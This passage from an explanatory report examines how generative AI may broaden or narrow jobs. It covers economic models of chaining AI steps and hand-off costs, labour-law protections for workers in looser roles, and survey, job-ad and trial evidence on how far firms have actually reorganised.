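time to check the last output ÷ (success rate of the first step × success rate of the second × … × success rate of the last).

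Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time. Getting one step right takes an average of 10 ÷ 0.9, or 11.1, minutes of checking. Two steps take 10 ÷ 0.81, or 12.3 minutes, and three take 13.7. Each added step makes failure more likely but doesn't require another check.

Suppose the data scientist can run an analysis by hand in 5 minutes. If AI ran it as a separate task, she would spend 11.1 minutes checking it, so she should do it herself. But if AI is already drafting the report that follows, adding the analysis to the chain takes only 1.2 more minutes, so the firm saves nearly four minutes by giving it to AI.

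The paper has a more extreme example with three steps. A person is better than AI at the first two when each is done separately, and AI is better at the third. Assigning each step to whoever does it better takes 35.4 units of time. Having AI do all three in a single chain takes 15.6, even though AI fails at the middle step seven times out of ten. The chain needs about four attempts on average, but each requires only a short check, and a success saves the person from doing the first step, which takes 25 units by hand.

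This is a problem for the procedure that advocates of task-based organisation recommend, in which a firm lists its tasks and decides one at a time which suit AI. That procedure would leave the first two steps with a person. It also means that workers can't count on keeping a task because they are better at it than the machine.

Progress in AI can therefore change work in jumps. Another of the paper's examples has one easy step and one hard one. The firm uses no AI until the technology's quality reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI only for the easy step, and each improvement saves less than the last. Above 0.92, it chains the two steps, and the saving from each further improvement jumps. A firm that has benefited little from the last few AI models could be close to such a threshold or far from one.

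### Scattered steps and the evidence for chains

A chain can only link neighbouring steps, so the order of the steps matters. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly, so exposure is one half whatever the order. Doing all four by hand takes 28 units of time. If good and bad steps alternate, the firm uses no AI, because any chain would include a bad step and not be worth forming, and checking each good step separately takes slightly longer than doing it by hand. If the two good steps are next to each other, one check covers both and the total falls to 24.2 units.

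To test the theory, the researchers needed to know whether AI could do each step, whether people use AI for it, and which steps come before and after it. The first of the two data sets they built covers more than 850 occupations and about 18,000 steps from O*NET (which calls them tasks). Human raters had already judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each step takes, and the AI company Anthropic had matched millions of conversations with its Claude chatbot to the same list. Since O*NET lists the steps alphabetically, the researchers asked another language model to put them in working order.

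The second data set comes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members document processes such as procurement in the order people carry them out. It has 13,482 steps in 525 groups of processes. The order of the steps is reliable, but the information about AI use is poor because the researchers had to copy it from the most similar O*NET step. In this data set, 4% of steps count as done with AI, compared with 13% in O*NET.

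They tested three predictions:

- **AI-executed steps should occur in runs.** The average run was 1.45 steps long in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both were longer than in 1,000 random rearrangements of the same data, but most runs were still a single step.
- **AI should be more likely to do a step whose neighbours it also does.** The researchers compared similar activities across O*NET occupations. Having an AI-executed step immediately before or after raised the probability by 4 to 6 percentage points in the stricter comparisons. Steps two places away made no clear difference. The business processes contained too few comparable steps for this test.
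- **Scattered exposure should lead to less use of AI.** This held only among the business processes, where, at equal exposure, a one-standard-deviation increase in scatter went with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. In O*NET the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Demirer and colleagues think the third prediction failed in O*NET because a language model had to guess the order of the steps. That is plausible, but the prediction held in the data set with weaker information about AI, so the result needs repeating with data that has good information on both AI and the order of steps.

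The data also can't show whether a run of AI-executed steps is a chain, because somebody may have asked Claude for two things separately and checked both. AI may also do neighbouring steps simply because they resemble each other, although the second test partly allows for this by comparing similar activities in different occupations. The researchers describe the results as associations. All three tests concern the use of AI within existing work, and none tests the theory of job boundaries, because too little time has passed for firms to redraw many of those boundaries.

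### Where one job ends and the next begins

In Demirer and colleagues' account, the size of a job depends on a trade-off between paying for skills a task doesn't use and spending time handing the task to someone else. Their example is a university professor who wipes the board after a lecture. A lower-paid worker could do it, but the professor would have to find that worker, explain what to clean and wait.

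In the model, a job's hourly pay equals the total skill it requires. The job's cost is that pay multiplied by the total time it takes, including the time the worker spends handing work to the next person.

The paper's example uses three unnamed tasks, but the data scientist's three can stand in for them. Framing the question needs skill 3 and takes 1 hour, and explaining it to someone else would take another 3 hours. Getting a sound report from the AI system needs skill 1 and takes 2 hours, and handing it on would take another half hour. Presenting the findings needs skill 2 and takes 2 hours, with no hand-off because it is the last task.

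With three separate jobs, framing costs 3 × (1 + 3) = 12, the report costs 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 and presenting costs 2 × 2 = 4, for a total of 18.5. If one person does both the framing and the report, that job costs (3 + 1) × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 14 and presenting still costs 4, for a total of 18, the lowest available.

| Who does what | With hand-offs | Without hand-offs | Framing needs only skill 1 | Presenting shrinks to skill 0.2, time 0.2 |
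|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | 18.5 | **9** | **10.5** | 14.54 |
| One person frames and gets the report, another presents | **18** | 16 | 11 | 14.04 |
| One person frames, another gets the report and presents | 24 | 15 | 16 | 14.64 |
| One person does everything | 30 | 30 | 20 | **13.44** |

If hand-offs cost nothing, three specialists would be cheapest by a wide margin, at 9, so hand-off costs are the only reason to combine tasks in this model. The two best designs with hand-offs also cost nearly the same. A good AI summary could cut the first hand-off from 3 hours to 2.8, and three separate jobs would then be cheapest, at 17.9.

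Demirer and colleagues explain in words how AI could move job boundaries in either direction. The last two columns of the table illustrate this by applying their formula to two cases they don't calculate.

In the first case, AI helps so much with framing questions that the task needs only skill 1. The hours spent on the long hand-off are now cheaper, so avoiding it saves less. Three separate jobs cost 10.5, compared with 11 for the old arrangement, and the data scientist's job gets narrower.

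In the second case, framing stays as it was, but AI prepares the presentation, leaving only a check that takes 0.2 hours and requires a skill level of 0.2. Adding this check to the data scientist's job hardly raises her pay and eliminates the half-hour hand-off. One broad job now costs 13.44, compared with 14.04 for the old arrangement.

The two cases differ only in their numbers, with the same technology, firm and formula in each. Without measurements, then, neither advocates of broad roles nor defenders of existing jobs can say the theory supports them. The theory also suggests that firms may be slow to act. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans finds that as long as the number of jobs stays the same, small technical changes alter what jobs contain, but adjusting the boundaries between jobs saves little. Larger reorganisations happen all at once, when a machine has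 standard interfaces or when the number of jobs changes.

### What the models leave out

Demirer and colleagues assume that the person at the end of a chain always spots a failure, and that checking takes no longer when AI has done more of the work. Experience of debugging unfamiliar code gives reason to doubt the second assumption. They reply that a chain still saves time if the extra checking takes less time than the added step would on its own. That limit can be tight: in the earlier example with the 5-minute analysis, the chain loses its advantage once the check takes just over 13 minutes instead of 10. Undetected errors are a more serious problem, because the formula ignores the harm they do. The model also treats failures as independent, so a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, but an AI system that misunderstands the question will probably misunderstand it again.

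Another weak point is how the model sets pay. It adds up the skills in a job as if they never overlapped, which makes broad jobs look very expensive. The paper defends this as a simplification and says the results only require each added step to need some extra skill, but the numbers are sensitive to it. In Gans's model, a job's wage depends only on its most expert task. Under that rule, giving all three tasks in the example to one person costs 15 instead of 30. That is close to the cheapest design, at 14.5, and less than three separate jobs, which still cost 18.5. Real pay probably lies between the two rules. Gans also warns that most estimates of AI's effect on wages assume that the tasks in each job stay the same.

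The set of steps is also fixed, so AI can't create new ones or make old ones unnecessary. Each worker does a block of neighbouring tasks, and the firm pays only for the time each unit of output takes. This fits a business with enough volume to keep every specialist busy. iKang got that volume by pooling scans from its branches, but a company with one data scientist can't hire a presenter for only a third of a job.

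The model isn't a direct comparison of fixed jobs and task-based organisation, because every job in it has one holder, who does the same tasks each time. The firm can choose which tasks make up each job, but it can't assign each task to whoever is free. The model does explain why hand-offs are expensive, and task-based organisation would probably involve more of them.

Both groups also assume that people do the work the firm assigns them. Fahn and two co-authors drop this assumption in a 2026 model of jobs in which employers can't write effort into a contract. In their model, AI can lower wages, make workers worse off and even reduce profits. Workers may adopt AI on their own even though both they and their employers end up worse off. Both groups also leave managers out of their models, though other economists have modelled AI as a problem solver inside a hierarchy.

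### What would have to be measured

To find out whether AI makes a given job broader or narrower, a researcher would need to know:

- how much skill and time each task takes by hand, and how much it takes to check AI's version;
- how often AI completes a whole sequence correctly, and how often the person checking misses a mistake;
- how long each hand-off takes, before and after AI;
- how far the skills for different tasks overlap, and how much more the firm must pay someone who has several of them.

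Predicting the number of jobs would also require an estimate of how much more customers buy when the service gets cheaper. Demirer and colleagues have written algorithms that could use detailed records of time and skill to find the cheapest or nearly cheapest arrangement of a real workflow. Some firms already log how long work waits between one person and the next, which would be a start. Exposure scores and job descriptions contain almost none of this information.

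The closest existing evidence on the breadth of work comes from freelancing. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares postings that involve AI skills, AI tools or correcting AI output with other postings. The AI-related postings include slightly more tasks on average, and more pairs of tasks that clients seldom requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets are about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same category and month.

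This fits the idea that AI makes it worthwhile to give one person a wider range of tasks. But the comparison is between different kinds of project, not the same work before and after AI, and clients may simply use AI on their bigger projects. The researchers say that direct evidence on how AI changes bundles of tasks is still limited. A freelance project also ends when the client accepts the work, so its breadth is a poor guide to whether employers are widening permanent jobs.

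## The case that workers pay for looser roles

A freelancer can ask for more money when a project gets broader, but an employee on a yearly salary can't easily do that every time her duties change. Labour scholars, unions and some management researchers therefore argue that when a firm loosens its roles, staff take on costs and risks that the firm used to carry. Employees could end up worse off even if the reorganisation works and saves the firm a great deal on hand-offs.

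### What a fixed job protects

A fixed job limits what an employer can ask for. In 1951 the economist Herbert Simon described employment as a deal in which a worker accepts, for an agreed wage, any instruction within a certain range. David Marsden, a British scholar of employment relations, argued in *A Theory of Employment Systems* (1999) that workers accept this open-ended deal partly because job rules make the range easy for both sides to check. Suppose an employer closes the business analyst's post and gives the work to the data scientist. If she has a job description, she can say the work is outside her job. If her title is "builder", the work may well be part of her job, and she can only argue that she has too much to do, which is harder to prove.

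Employers also use jobs to set pay grades. Dangi describes a payroll administrator who now spends less time entering data and more time investigating anomalies and explaining decisions (Dangi (2026), in *How AI is reshaping jobs*). The new work takes more judgement and might deserve a higher grade, but the title and description stay the same, so nobody reviews the pay. Junior staff can face a similar problem. Grainger reports that AI frees them to check its output and take charge of deliverables much earlier in their careers. Without a grade for those responsibilities, the firm may pay a junior salary for more senior work. The payroll example also weakens the critics' case, since a fixed job protects pay only if somebody keeps its description up to date.

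On a conventional career ladder, a data scientist knows what a senior data scientist does and can ask to be judged against that. If she moves from project to project, her promotion depends on who picks her and whether anyone records what she did. *The rise of the 'two-job job'* (Lin, 2026) reports a two-year field study by Karunakaran, Kellogg and Wiesenfeld of a law firm and an academic medical centre whose staff were building AI tools for the whole organisation. The staff did a lot of experimenting and checking on top of their normal jobs, and much of it went unseen by leaders. At the law firm, which gave limited support, more than 80% of the experts involved eventually dropped out, and three tools are in use. The medical centre wrote the work into job responsibilities, performance reviews and promotions, and has 141 tools in use. The two organisations differ in too many ways to attribute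 the whole gap to promotion rules, but unrewarded work outside the job description seems to have hurt the law firm as well as its staff.

Other employers recognise a title like "data scientist" and know roughly what to pay for it, but they can infer much less from "builder". If AI laboratories use vague titles partly to put off rival recruiters, as Wilkie-Rogers suspects, their employees may get fewer outside offers and so have less leverage when they ask for a raise. A vague title is a bigger problem for people leaving an obscure company, because they can't rely on a famous employer's name instead.

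Some advisers would go further and move some work out of full-time jobs. Rishad Tobaccowala, who wrote *Rethinking Work*, told HR Brew (2025) that personnel departments should spread tasks across full-time, part-time, contract and freelance workers and AI. A salaried data scientist still gets paid on a quiet afternoon, but a freelancer who sells only the finished analysis does not, so the cost of idle time shifts from the firm to the worker.

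### Cutting employees without cutting the work

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, objects to the phrase "job cuts". "It is employees that are cut," he told Lin, and those who remain have to cover the same work. A firm cuts a job when AI takes over the business analyst's tasks and the post is closed. If the data scientist inherits those tasks instead, the firm has cut an employee and saved a salary by giving her more work. The org chart looks the same in both cases. Looser roles make the second case harder to spot, because there is no vacant post to show which work nobody has time for.

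Cappelli bases his view that much of the work remains on case studies. In one, a unit of the digital services company Ricoh processes insurance claims, the kind of routine work that AI should automate easily. Fortune (2026) reports that a team of six, half of them outside consultants, spent a year getting the system to run. At first the AI did the job well but cost three times as much as the staff. The unit eventually tripled its performance, yet headcount fell only from 44 to 39, because people still had to track down problems, which is harder when AI causes them. Cappelli saw no job cuts in the units he studied at other companies, including Mastercard and the manufacturer Jabil.

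Cappelli says the monthly AI fees of about $200,000 exceeded what the unit had spent on pay for the task, but Ashok Shenoy, a Ricoh vice-president, says the project broke even in under a year and cut total costs by an estimated 15%. Both can be right if the old process had large costs besides pay, or if the saving is per claim. They agree that the gain didn't come mainly from having fewer people.

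Even these successful projects took a long time to free up much labour, so a firm that dismisses people when it announces its AI plans will probably leave their work to colleagues for a while. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester finds 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, and expects them to reverse half of those layoffs quietly, offshore or at lower wages. Rehiring on that scale would suggest that the work had never gone away. Someone who returns on less pay has lost her grade even though the firm still needs her work.

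The consultancy Korn Ferry surveyed more than 16,000 professionals, and 61% said they were doing the work of more than one role. That fits Cappelli's account, but it doesn't show how many of them took over a dismissed colleague's tasks, or what they were paid for the extra work.

His claim is too strong if taken literally. At the health-check company iKang, much of the radiologists' work disappeared, and those who stayed got raises. Determining whether a firm has reduced the work or only the number of people doing it requires measuring how long the work takes before and after.

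### Equal pay without a shared title

An equal-pay claim needs a comparison, usually with a colleague of the other sex. If 140 people share one broad role and each does a different mix of tasks, it is hard to tell which of them do the same work. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive partly addresses this by requiring employers to compare the value of work by skills, effort, responsibility, working conditions and any other factor relevant to the job, rather than by title. A data scientist can therefore compare herself with a man in a different post if the two jobs score about the same.

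Workers can ask for the average pay of women and of men in their category, meaning everyone who does the same work or work of equal value. If the gap in any category is at least 5%, an employer with 100 or more workers must justify it, close it within six months or review pay jointly with workers' representatives. The way a firm draws its categories can therefore affect both the averages workers see and whether the firm must act.

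Suppose a firm employs five women as data scientists at an average of €50,000 and five men at €54,000. The women earn 7.4% less, so the rule applies. The firm then puts them in one category with ten business analysts, five women averaging €54,000 and five men averaging €52,000. Women in the merged category average €52,000 and men €53,000, a gap of 1.9%. The firm no longer has to justify the gap, although nobody's pay has changed. The directive allows this only if the data scientists and the analysts do work of equal value, in which case a woman in either group can compare her pay with that of men in both.

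Pay comparisons are harder to make when work is organised by task, because they depend on records of who did what. The directive puts some of the risk of missing records on the employer, since a firm that hasn't met its transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate. This rule builds on *Danfoss*, a 1989 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an employer bears the burden of proof if its pay system is totally opaque. Workers may also compare their pay with a former colleague's, or use statistics if no real comparator exists.

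These rules cover only pay differences between women and men, so they do not help a man who earns less than another man for the same work. They also apply only to people in an employment relationship, which excludes genuinely self-employed freelancers. Splitting a job into freelance tasks can therefore take the work outside the directive.

Most EU countries also missed the June 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law. By 18 September, only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully done so, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026). Littler's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026) reports that a Spanish decree intended to do the same took effect on 19 November. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2026) wants the law to presume that firms following collective agreements comply, so employees at those firms would first have to produce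 evidence that they don't.

### Changing someone's duties

In Britain, an employer and employee must normally both agree to a change in the contract, according to *Considering changes*, a guide from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes. If the contract has a flexibility clause, however, the employer can make some changes alone. The government's guide *Changing an employment contract* says that employers can use such clauses only for reasonable changes. Guidance from the TUC, the British federation of unions, gives completely changing someone's job role as an example of unreasonable conduct. It also says that employers must meet affected staff, or their recognised union, before changing a contract and let them suggest alternatives.

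An employee who refuses may still lose her job. Some employers dismiss people and offer to rehire them on new terms, a practice known as fire and rehire. The Employment Rights Act 2025 restricts this, and Withers' *Revised ERA 2025 confirms that 'fire and rehire' restrictions are likely* (2026) reports that in July the government still expected the rules to take effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, dismissing someone to force through a change to pay, hours, pensions, shift patterns or time off will be automatically unfair, with a narrow exception for firms in serious financial trouble. McGuireWoods' *UK Employment Rights Act 2025 Puts Restrictions on Changing Contract Terms* notes that this protection does not cover job titles and duties. If an employer dismisses someone over a change to those, a tribunal will decide whether the dismissal was fair. It will have to consider how the employer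 consulted and what it offered in return, according to a UK government factsheet (2026).

The new law will make it very difficult for the data scientist's employer to cut her salary. Having her do the analyst's work as well for the same salary will be easier, though she may see little difference between the two. The government made this distinction deliberately. It narrowed the bill in July 2025, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, after complaints that employees might be able to veto any change to their terms. Hellewell (2026), in *Employment Rights Act*, advises employers to build flexibility into their contracts before the rules start. New employees may then agree to a wide range of duties when they sign.

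American disclosure rules require less. Since October, employers in Connecticut that give formal notice of layoffs must say whether AI or other new technology is involved, according to Brightmine's *Beware the AI Job-Cutting Trap*. They don't have to consult anyone about the duties of the people who stay.

Unions can bargain over what the law leaves open. The Writers Guild of America did this in its 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios, which ran until May 2026. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for a full script, so they could have generated a script with AI and hired a writer to "rewrite" it. Under the agreement, AI-generated text didn't count in setting the writer's fee or credit. Studios also had to tell writers when material came from AI, and couldn't require them to use AI software. Screenwriters mostly work from project to project and have few of the protections of a fixed job,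 but they were protected here because their union had negotiated a definition of each piece of work and a minimum price for it.

### What could replace the title

The screenwriters' example supports advocates of looser roles, because it suggests that workers can be protected without a permanent job description. According to Grainger, Bersin wants organisations to reward expertise and results and let people move between roles. Olman advises spelling out pay and progression so that employees can see how to advance without a ladder of titles. The EU directive already requires employers to show workers the criteria for pay and progression, although countries may exempt firms with fewer than 50 workers from the progression requirement.

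Skill-based pay is the main proposal for replacing the pay grade. The firm pays the data scientist for each skill she can demonstrate, whether or not she uses it that week, so learning the analyst's work would earn her a raise. Factories tried this long before generative AI. In 1998 Murray and Gerhart compared an American plant that had adopted skill-based pay with a similar one that had not, and found that the first had 58% higher productivity and 16% lower labour costs per part. But the study covered only one plant with skill-based pay, and the quality of its parts was easy to measure. In office work, somebody has to decide who has which skill, and a project leader's opinion is less reliable than a test. If AI makes a skill less valuable and the firm stops paying for it, the worker bears the risk again.

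Large Japanese companies combined loose roles with strong protection for decades. They paid regular employees largely according to personal rank rather than the job they held, moved them between departments, and offered long-term job security in return. Advocates of task-based organisation rarely propose similar security. Some of these companies, including Hitachi and Fujitsu, have recently moved towards more clearly defined jobs.

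Fixed jobs can also trap people. A payroll administrator who could do an analyst's work may never get the chance if the firm recruits analysts only from among analysts. Job classification can also undervalue work typically done by women when it relies on gender stereotypes, as the Council of the EU warns in the directive's preamble. A worker in an undervalued grade could do better under a looser system with published criteria. But if the firm drops the grades and publishes nothing in their place, she has even less to support a complaint.

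### Facts and fairness

Part of this dispute is factual. Researchers could find out whether the amount of work fell after a layoff, whether people in merged roles earn more than before, and whether a vague title makes it harder to find the next job. To do so, they would need to follow the same workers through a reorganisation, including those who left.

Better data would not settle whether workers should share in the savings from looser roles, or whether they should be free to refuse the extra tasks. Suppose AI saves the data scientist ten hours a week and she spends them on all of the analyst's tasks, so her hours don't change. Cappelli's objection about uncovered work doesn't apply, and the firm has saved a salary. The firm can argue that it paid for the AI and that she still works a normal week. She can reply that she now answers for two people's work and should share in the saving.

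## How far firms have reorganised so far

The arguments for and against looser roles assume that AI is leading firms to change jobs, but sceptics think this is still mostly talk. In August, Mousicos (2026) wrote in *Study*, on the trade site Tech.co, that companies had not yet redesigned jobs around AI. Two months later, Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026), a research firm's report for technology chiefs, described organisations as "largely still structured for human execution".

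AI adoption has grown. According to surveys cited in *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), 26% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in late 2024, and 43% did in early 2026. In the EU, 13.5% of companies with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2024, and 20% did in 2025. The American and European figures aren't comparable, because one set counts workers and the other counts companies, including those with only one AI tool. Neither set measures whether jobs have changed.

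### What company leaders report

Mousicos took the claim from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which found that 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs around AI. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, so the figure was almost a year old when Mousicos reported it as new.

Deloitte sells advice on adopting AI, so companies that have yet to redesign their jobs are potential clients. The web page for its survey, *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, invites readers to start their "Agentic Journey" with the firm. But the page also describes the sample as organisations "on the leading edge of AI". If most of those have not redesigned their jobs, ordinary companies have probably done even less.

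Other answers in the survey suggest more change. About 34% of leaders said their companies were using AI to transform products, processes or business models deeply, another 30% were redesigning key processes, and 37% reported little or no change to processes. These answers don't strictly contradict the 84%, because a bank can send loan applications through its departments in a different order without changing any loan officer's duties. But it is hard to redesign a key process without changing anyone's tasks, so some leaders probably exaggerated the changes to their processes, or counted only formal changes to job descriptions as job redesign.

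The survey also found that 53% of the companies had considered organising staff in pods (small teams) or in other non-hierarchical ways, but only 16% had done so to a great extent. Among leaders, 82% thought that AI would fully automate at least a tenth of their companies' jobs within three years.

### Hiring reallocation and job redesign in American job ads

Job ads offer a check on what leaders say. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) uses a sample of 9.4 million of the more than 188 million job ads that American employers posted online between January 2021 and June 2025. For each half-year, the researchers grouped the ads by occupation, industry and seniority and drew 5% of each group.

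They then measured each ad's exposure to AI. They used one language model to extract three to ten tasks from each ad and another to assess whether current AI tools could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task counted in full if an ordinary chatbot could save that much time, and half if it would take extra software, such as a connection to the company's own documents. Tasks that needed specialised skills counted double. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ad for a senior technical consultant scored 0.87 and one for a shop assistant less than 0.1. They applied the same standard to ads from every year, so a change in the average score reflects what employers wrote rather than progress in AI.

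Average exposure can fall for two reasons. Employers may advertise fewer of the exposed jobs (hiring reallocation), or they may advertise the same jobs with fewer exposed tasks (job redesign). To separate these, Wang and colleagues made three calculations for each group of ads and added up the results:

- **reallocation** = change in the group's share of ads × its old exposure;
- **redesign** = the group's old share of ads × change in its exposure;
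- **interaction** = change in its share × change in its exposure.

Suppose an employer advertises only for data scientists and warehouse workers, in equal numbers. Data scientists start with an exposure of 0.6 and warehouse workers with 0.2. Later, data scientists make up 40% of the ads and their exposure has dropped to 0.5.

| Job type | Share of ads | Exposure | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
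|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 50% → 40% | 0.6 → 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Warehouse workers | 50% → 60% | 0.2 → 0.2 | +0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| All ads | 100% | 0.40 → 0.32 | −0.04 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Average exposure would have fallen by 0.04 if the employer had changed only its mix of hires, and by 0.05 if it had changed only the data scientists' tasks. These add up to 0.09, but the actual fall is 0.08 because the redesigned data scientist job now makes up a smaller share of the ads. The interaction term corrects for the 0.01 difference.

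In the real ads, average exposure peaked at 0.415 in early 2022 and dropped below its 2021 level in 2023. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the change to hiring reallocation, 39.5% to job redesign and 8.5% to the interaction. These percentages compare the absolute sizes of the three components, so they aren't exact shares of the fall. The same method would give 40% reallocation, 50% redesign and 10% interaction for the example above, even though the interaction made the fall smaller.

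The fall was also small. Average exposure was about 0.40 in 2021, and it was 0.006 lower by the third quarter of 2024 and 0.020 lower by the second quarter of 2025. If redesign accounted for about two fifths of the 0.020 fall, it lowered average exposure by less than 0.01. Employers could produce a change of that size by replacing one fully exposed task out of ten in one ad out of ten. Larger changes in some jobs may have cancelled each other out, but the ads provide no evidence that employers have rewritten most jobs.

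### Junior and senior ads

The split between reallocation and redesign varies with seniority:

| Ads | Number in sample | Average exposure | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 655,229 | 0.426 | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Intermediate | 8,135,089 | 0.381 | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Senior | 582,774 | 0.582 | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |
| All | 9,373,092 | 0.396 | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |

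For senior posts, employers mostly changed which jobs they advertised. This reallocation was also the largest component for junior posts, but there it often happened together with redesign, so the interaction between the two is large. Employers advertised more junior jobs where exposure to AI was falling and fewer where it was rising.

Redesign matters most among ads classed as intermediate, which make up 87% of the sample. This category includes every ad without clear wording about seniority, so it mixes jobs at different levels. If employers began recruiting for a different mix of those levels, the calculation would count that change as redesign. The overall figure of 39.5% depends heavily on this category.

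### Is AI the cause?

Wang and colleagues had no data on which employers used AI, so they can't rule out that employers changed their ads for other reasons.

The timing is one reason for doubt. Ads for senior roles began shifting away from exposed jobs in the second quarter of 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November. Something else must have started the shift, and interest rates are an obvious candidate. Finance, professional services and information are the most exposed sectors and are also sensitive to borrowing costs, which the Federal Reserve was raising sharply at the time.

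The researchers tested this explanation by repeating the calculation within each sector, so that a general hiring slump in finance could no longer affect the result. Redesign stayed about the same size and began at the same time, while reallocation shrank modestly. Sector-wide slumps are therefore unlikely to explain the redesign figure. The test would still miss an effect within a sector, for example if banks responded to higher interest rates by hiring fewer analysts but just as many branch staff.

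The decline in remote work is another possible cause of lower average exposure. Before ChatGPT, remote jobs averaged 0.645 on the exposure scale, compared with 0.386 for on-site jobs. Remote jobs' share of ads later fell from 6.1% to 5.1%. Employers who wanted people back in the office would therefore have lowered average exposure even if AI played no part in their decision.

The redesign the study reports may also come from a change in which companies are advertising. The study compares groups of similar ads, not successive ads for the same post, so a group's average exposure can fall because different companies are recruiting. The method also misses some real redesign, and could entirely miss merged roles, which are one of the main changes that advocates of task-based organisation recommend. If a firm merges a data scientist's job with a business analyst's and the two are equally exposed,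 the merged job has the same score as before.

### What European workers notice

Workers may see changes in their jobs that never appear in a job ad. Henseke analysed the European Working Conditions Survey, a set of face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, held mostly in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% used generative AI at work, with national shares ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

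When asked about technology in general, 24% of workers said it had removed some of their tasks and 34% said it had created new ones. AI users were 13 percentage points more likely to report lost tasks than otherwise similar workers who did not use AI, and 10 points more likely to report new ones. But people whose jobs are already changing may be quicker to take up AI. If the data scientist's employer replaces its database system, she may get new tasks and start using a chatbot in the same month, without either causing the other.

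To test whether AI use causes task change, Henseke divided workers who use computers into 344 groups by country and broad occupation. Henseke then predicted each group's AI use from the occupation's exposure to AI and how common AI was among other workers in the country, and tested whether groups with higher predicted use reported more task change. This method can identify the effect of AI only if exposed occupations in countries with high AI use weren't changing faster for some other reason, such as a wider move to digital systems.

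Henseke found no detectable effect of AI use on either lost or new tasks. The result is more convincing for lost tasks, where the estimate is negative and nearly rules out that AI removed tasks on average. For new tasks, a 10-percentage-point increase in AI use is estimated to raise the share of workers with new tasks by 1 point, give or take about 3 points. That is the same rate as the original gap in new tasks between AI users and other workers, so the data can't rule out that AI created the new tasks its users reported.

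The survey also counted anyone who used AI at work as a user, whether they opened ChatGPT once a month or worked with it all day. Light use is unlikely to change anyone's tasks. Employer encouragement may matter too. Henseke cites Danish research in which about 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks because of AI, rising to 17% in workplaces where the employer actively promoted it.

### What happens when individuals get access

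A randomised trial avoids the problem that workers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. About half, chosen at random, got access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the email, meeting and document software they already used. The researchers tracked activity in that software for six months but did not see what anyone wrote.

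Before the trial, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average, and by 3.6 hours for people who used it in at least half of the weeks. In a revised version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues report that the 80% of workers with access who used the tool saved two hours a week in the second half of the trial. Regular users also gained about four hours of uninterrupted time a week.

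Little else changed. Copilot users spent as long in meetings as before, answered about as many email conversations and were the main author of about as many documents, though they finished documents written with colleagues about 25% faster. Dillon and colleagues conclude that people changed what they could change alone, such as how they handled their inboxes, but did not take on different responsibilities. They inferred this from counts of meetings and documents, so they would not have noticed if a data scientist wrote the same number of reports but about quite different things.

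Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot and would presumably have welcomed evidence of larger effects. That makes the lack of wider change more believable. But the trial could hardly have detected reorganisation by a whole firm, because each company could buy only 300 licences and the typical participant had only one close colleague with access. A team is unlikely to cancel its weekly meeting when only a few members can get an AI summary of it.

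Copilot use varied widely between firms. At one firm, participants with access used it in 6% of weeks, and at another in 75%. Differences between employers explained about a quarter of the variation in use, more than twice as much as participants' earlier working habits did. Training or management may be the reason, but the researchers had no data on either.

### How these findings fit together

The four studies cover different periods and would each miss different kinds of change:

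| Study | Period | Evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | September 2023 to October 2024 | Software activity of individuals with AI access | Changes that need a whole team or firm |
| Henseke | Mostly the first half of 2024 | European workers' reports of task change | Small changes and anything later |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2021 to June 2025 | Tasks in American job ads | What existing staff do |
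| Deloitte | August and September 2025 | Senior leaders' answers | Informal changes that leaders don't know about |

Actual work can change much more slowly than job ads, which describe the jobs employers want to fill. A manager can rewrite the ad for the next data scientist while those already on the team carry on as before. New duties then spread only as staff are replaced. Even if every change in the American ads had reached the workplace at once, it would have been too small for most workers to mention in an interview.

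In the American ads, redesign was close to zero until the third quarter of 2023 and then grew. Most of the European interviews took place within a year of that, in countries where few people used AI at work, so a survey with the same questions today might well find an effect.

Leaders and workers can also give different answers about the same job. If AI now drafts the data scientist's reports, she may feel her work has changed a lot, while her director truthfully tells Deloitte that the company has not redesigned her job. A firm can also announce new roles without changing anyone's work, as WPP may have done.

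Only a minority of firms had deliberately redesigned jobs by late 2025, so the sceptics are mostly right on that point. Employers were, however, advertising a different mix of jobs, though AI is only one possible reason. There is much less evidence on task-based organisation. None of the four studies measured it, and the 16% of companies that had moved to pods or similar structures is at best a rough guide, because a pod can consist entirely of people with fixed jobs.

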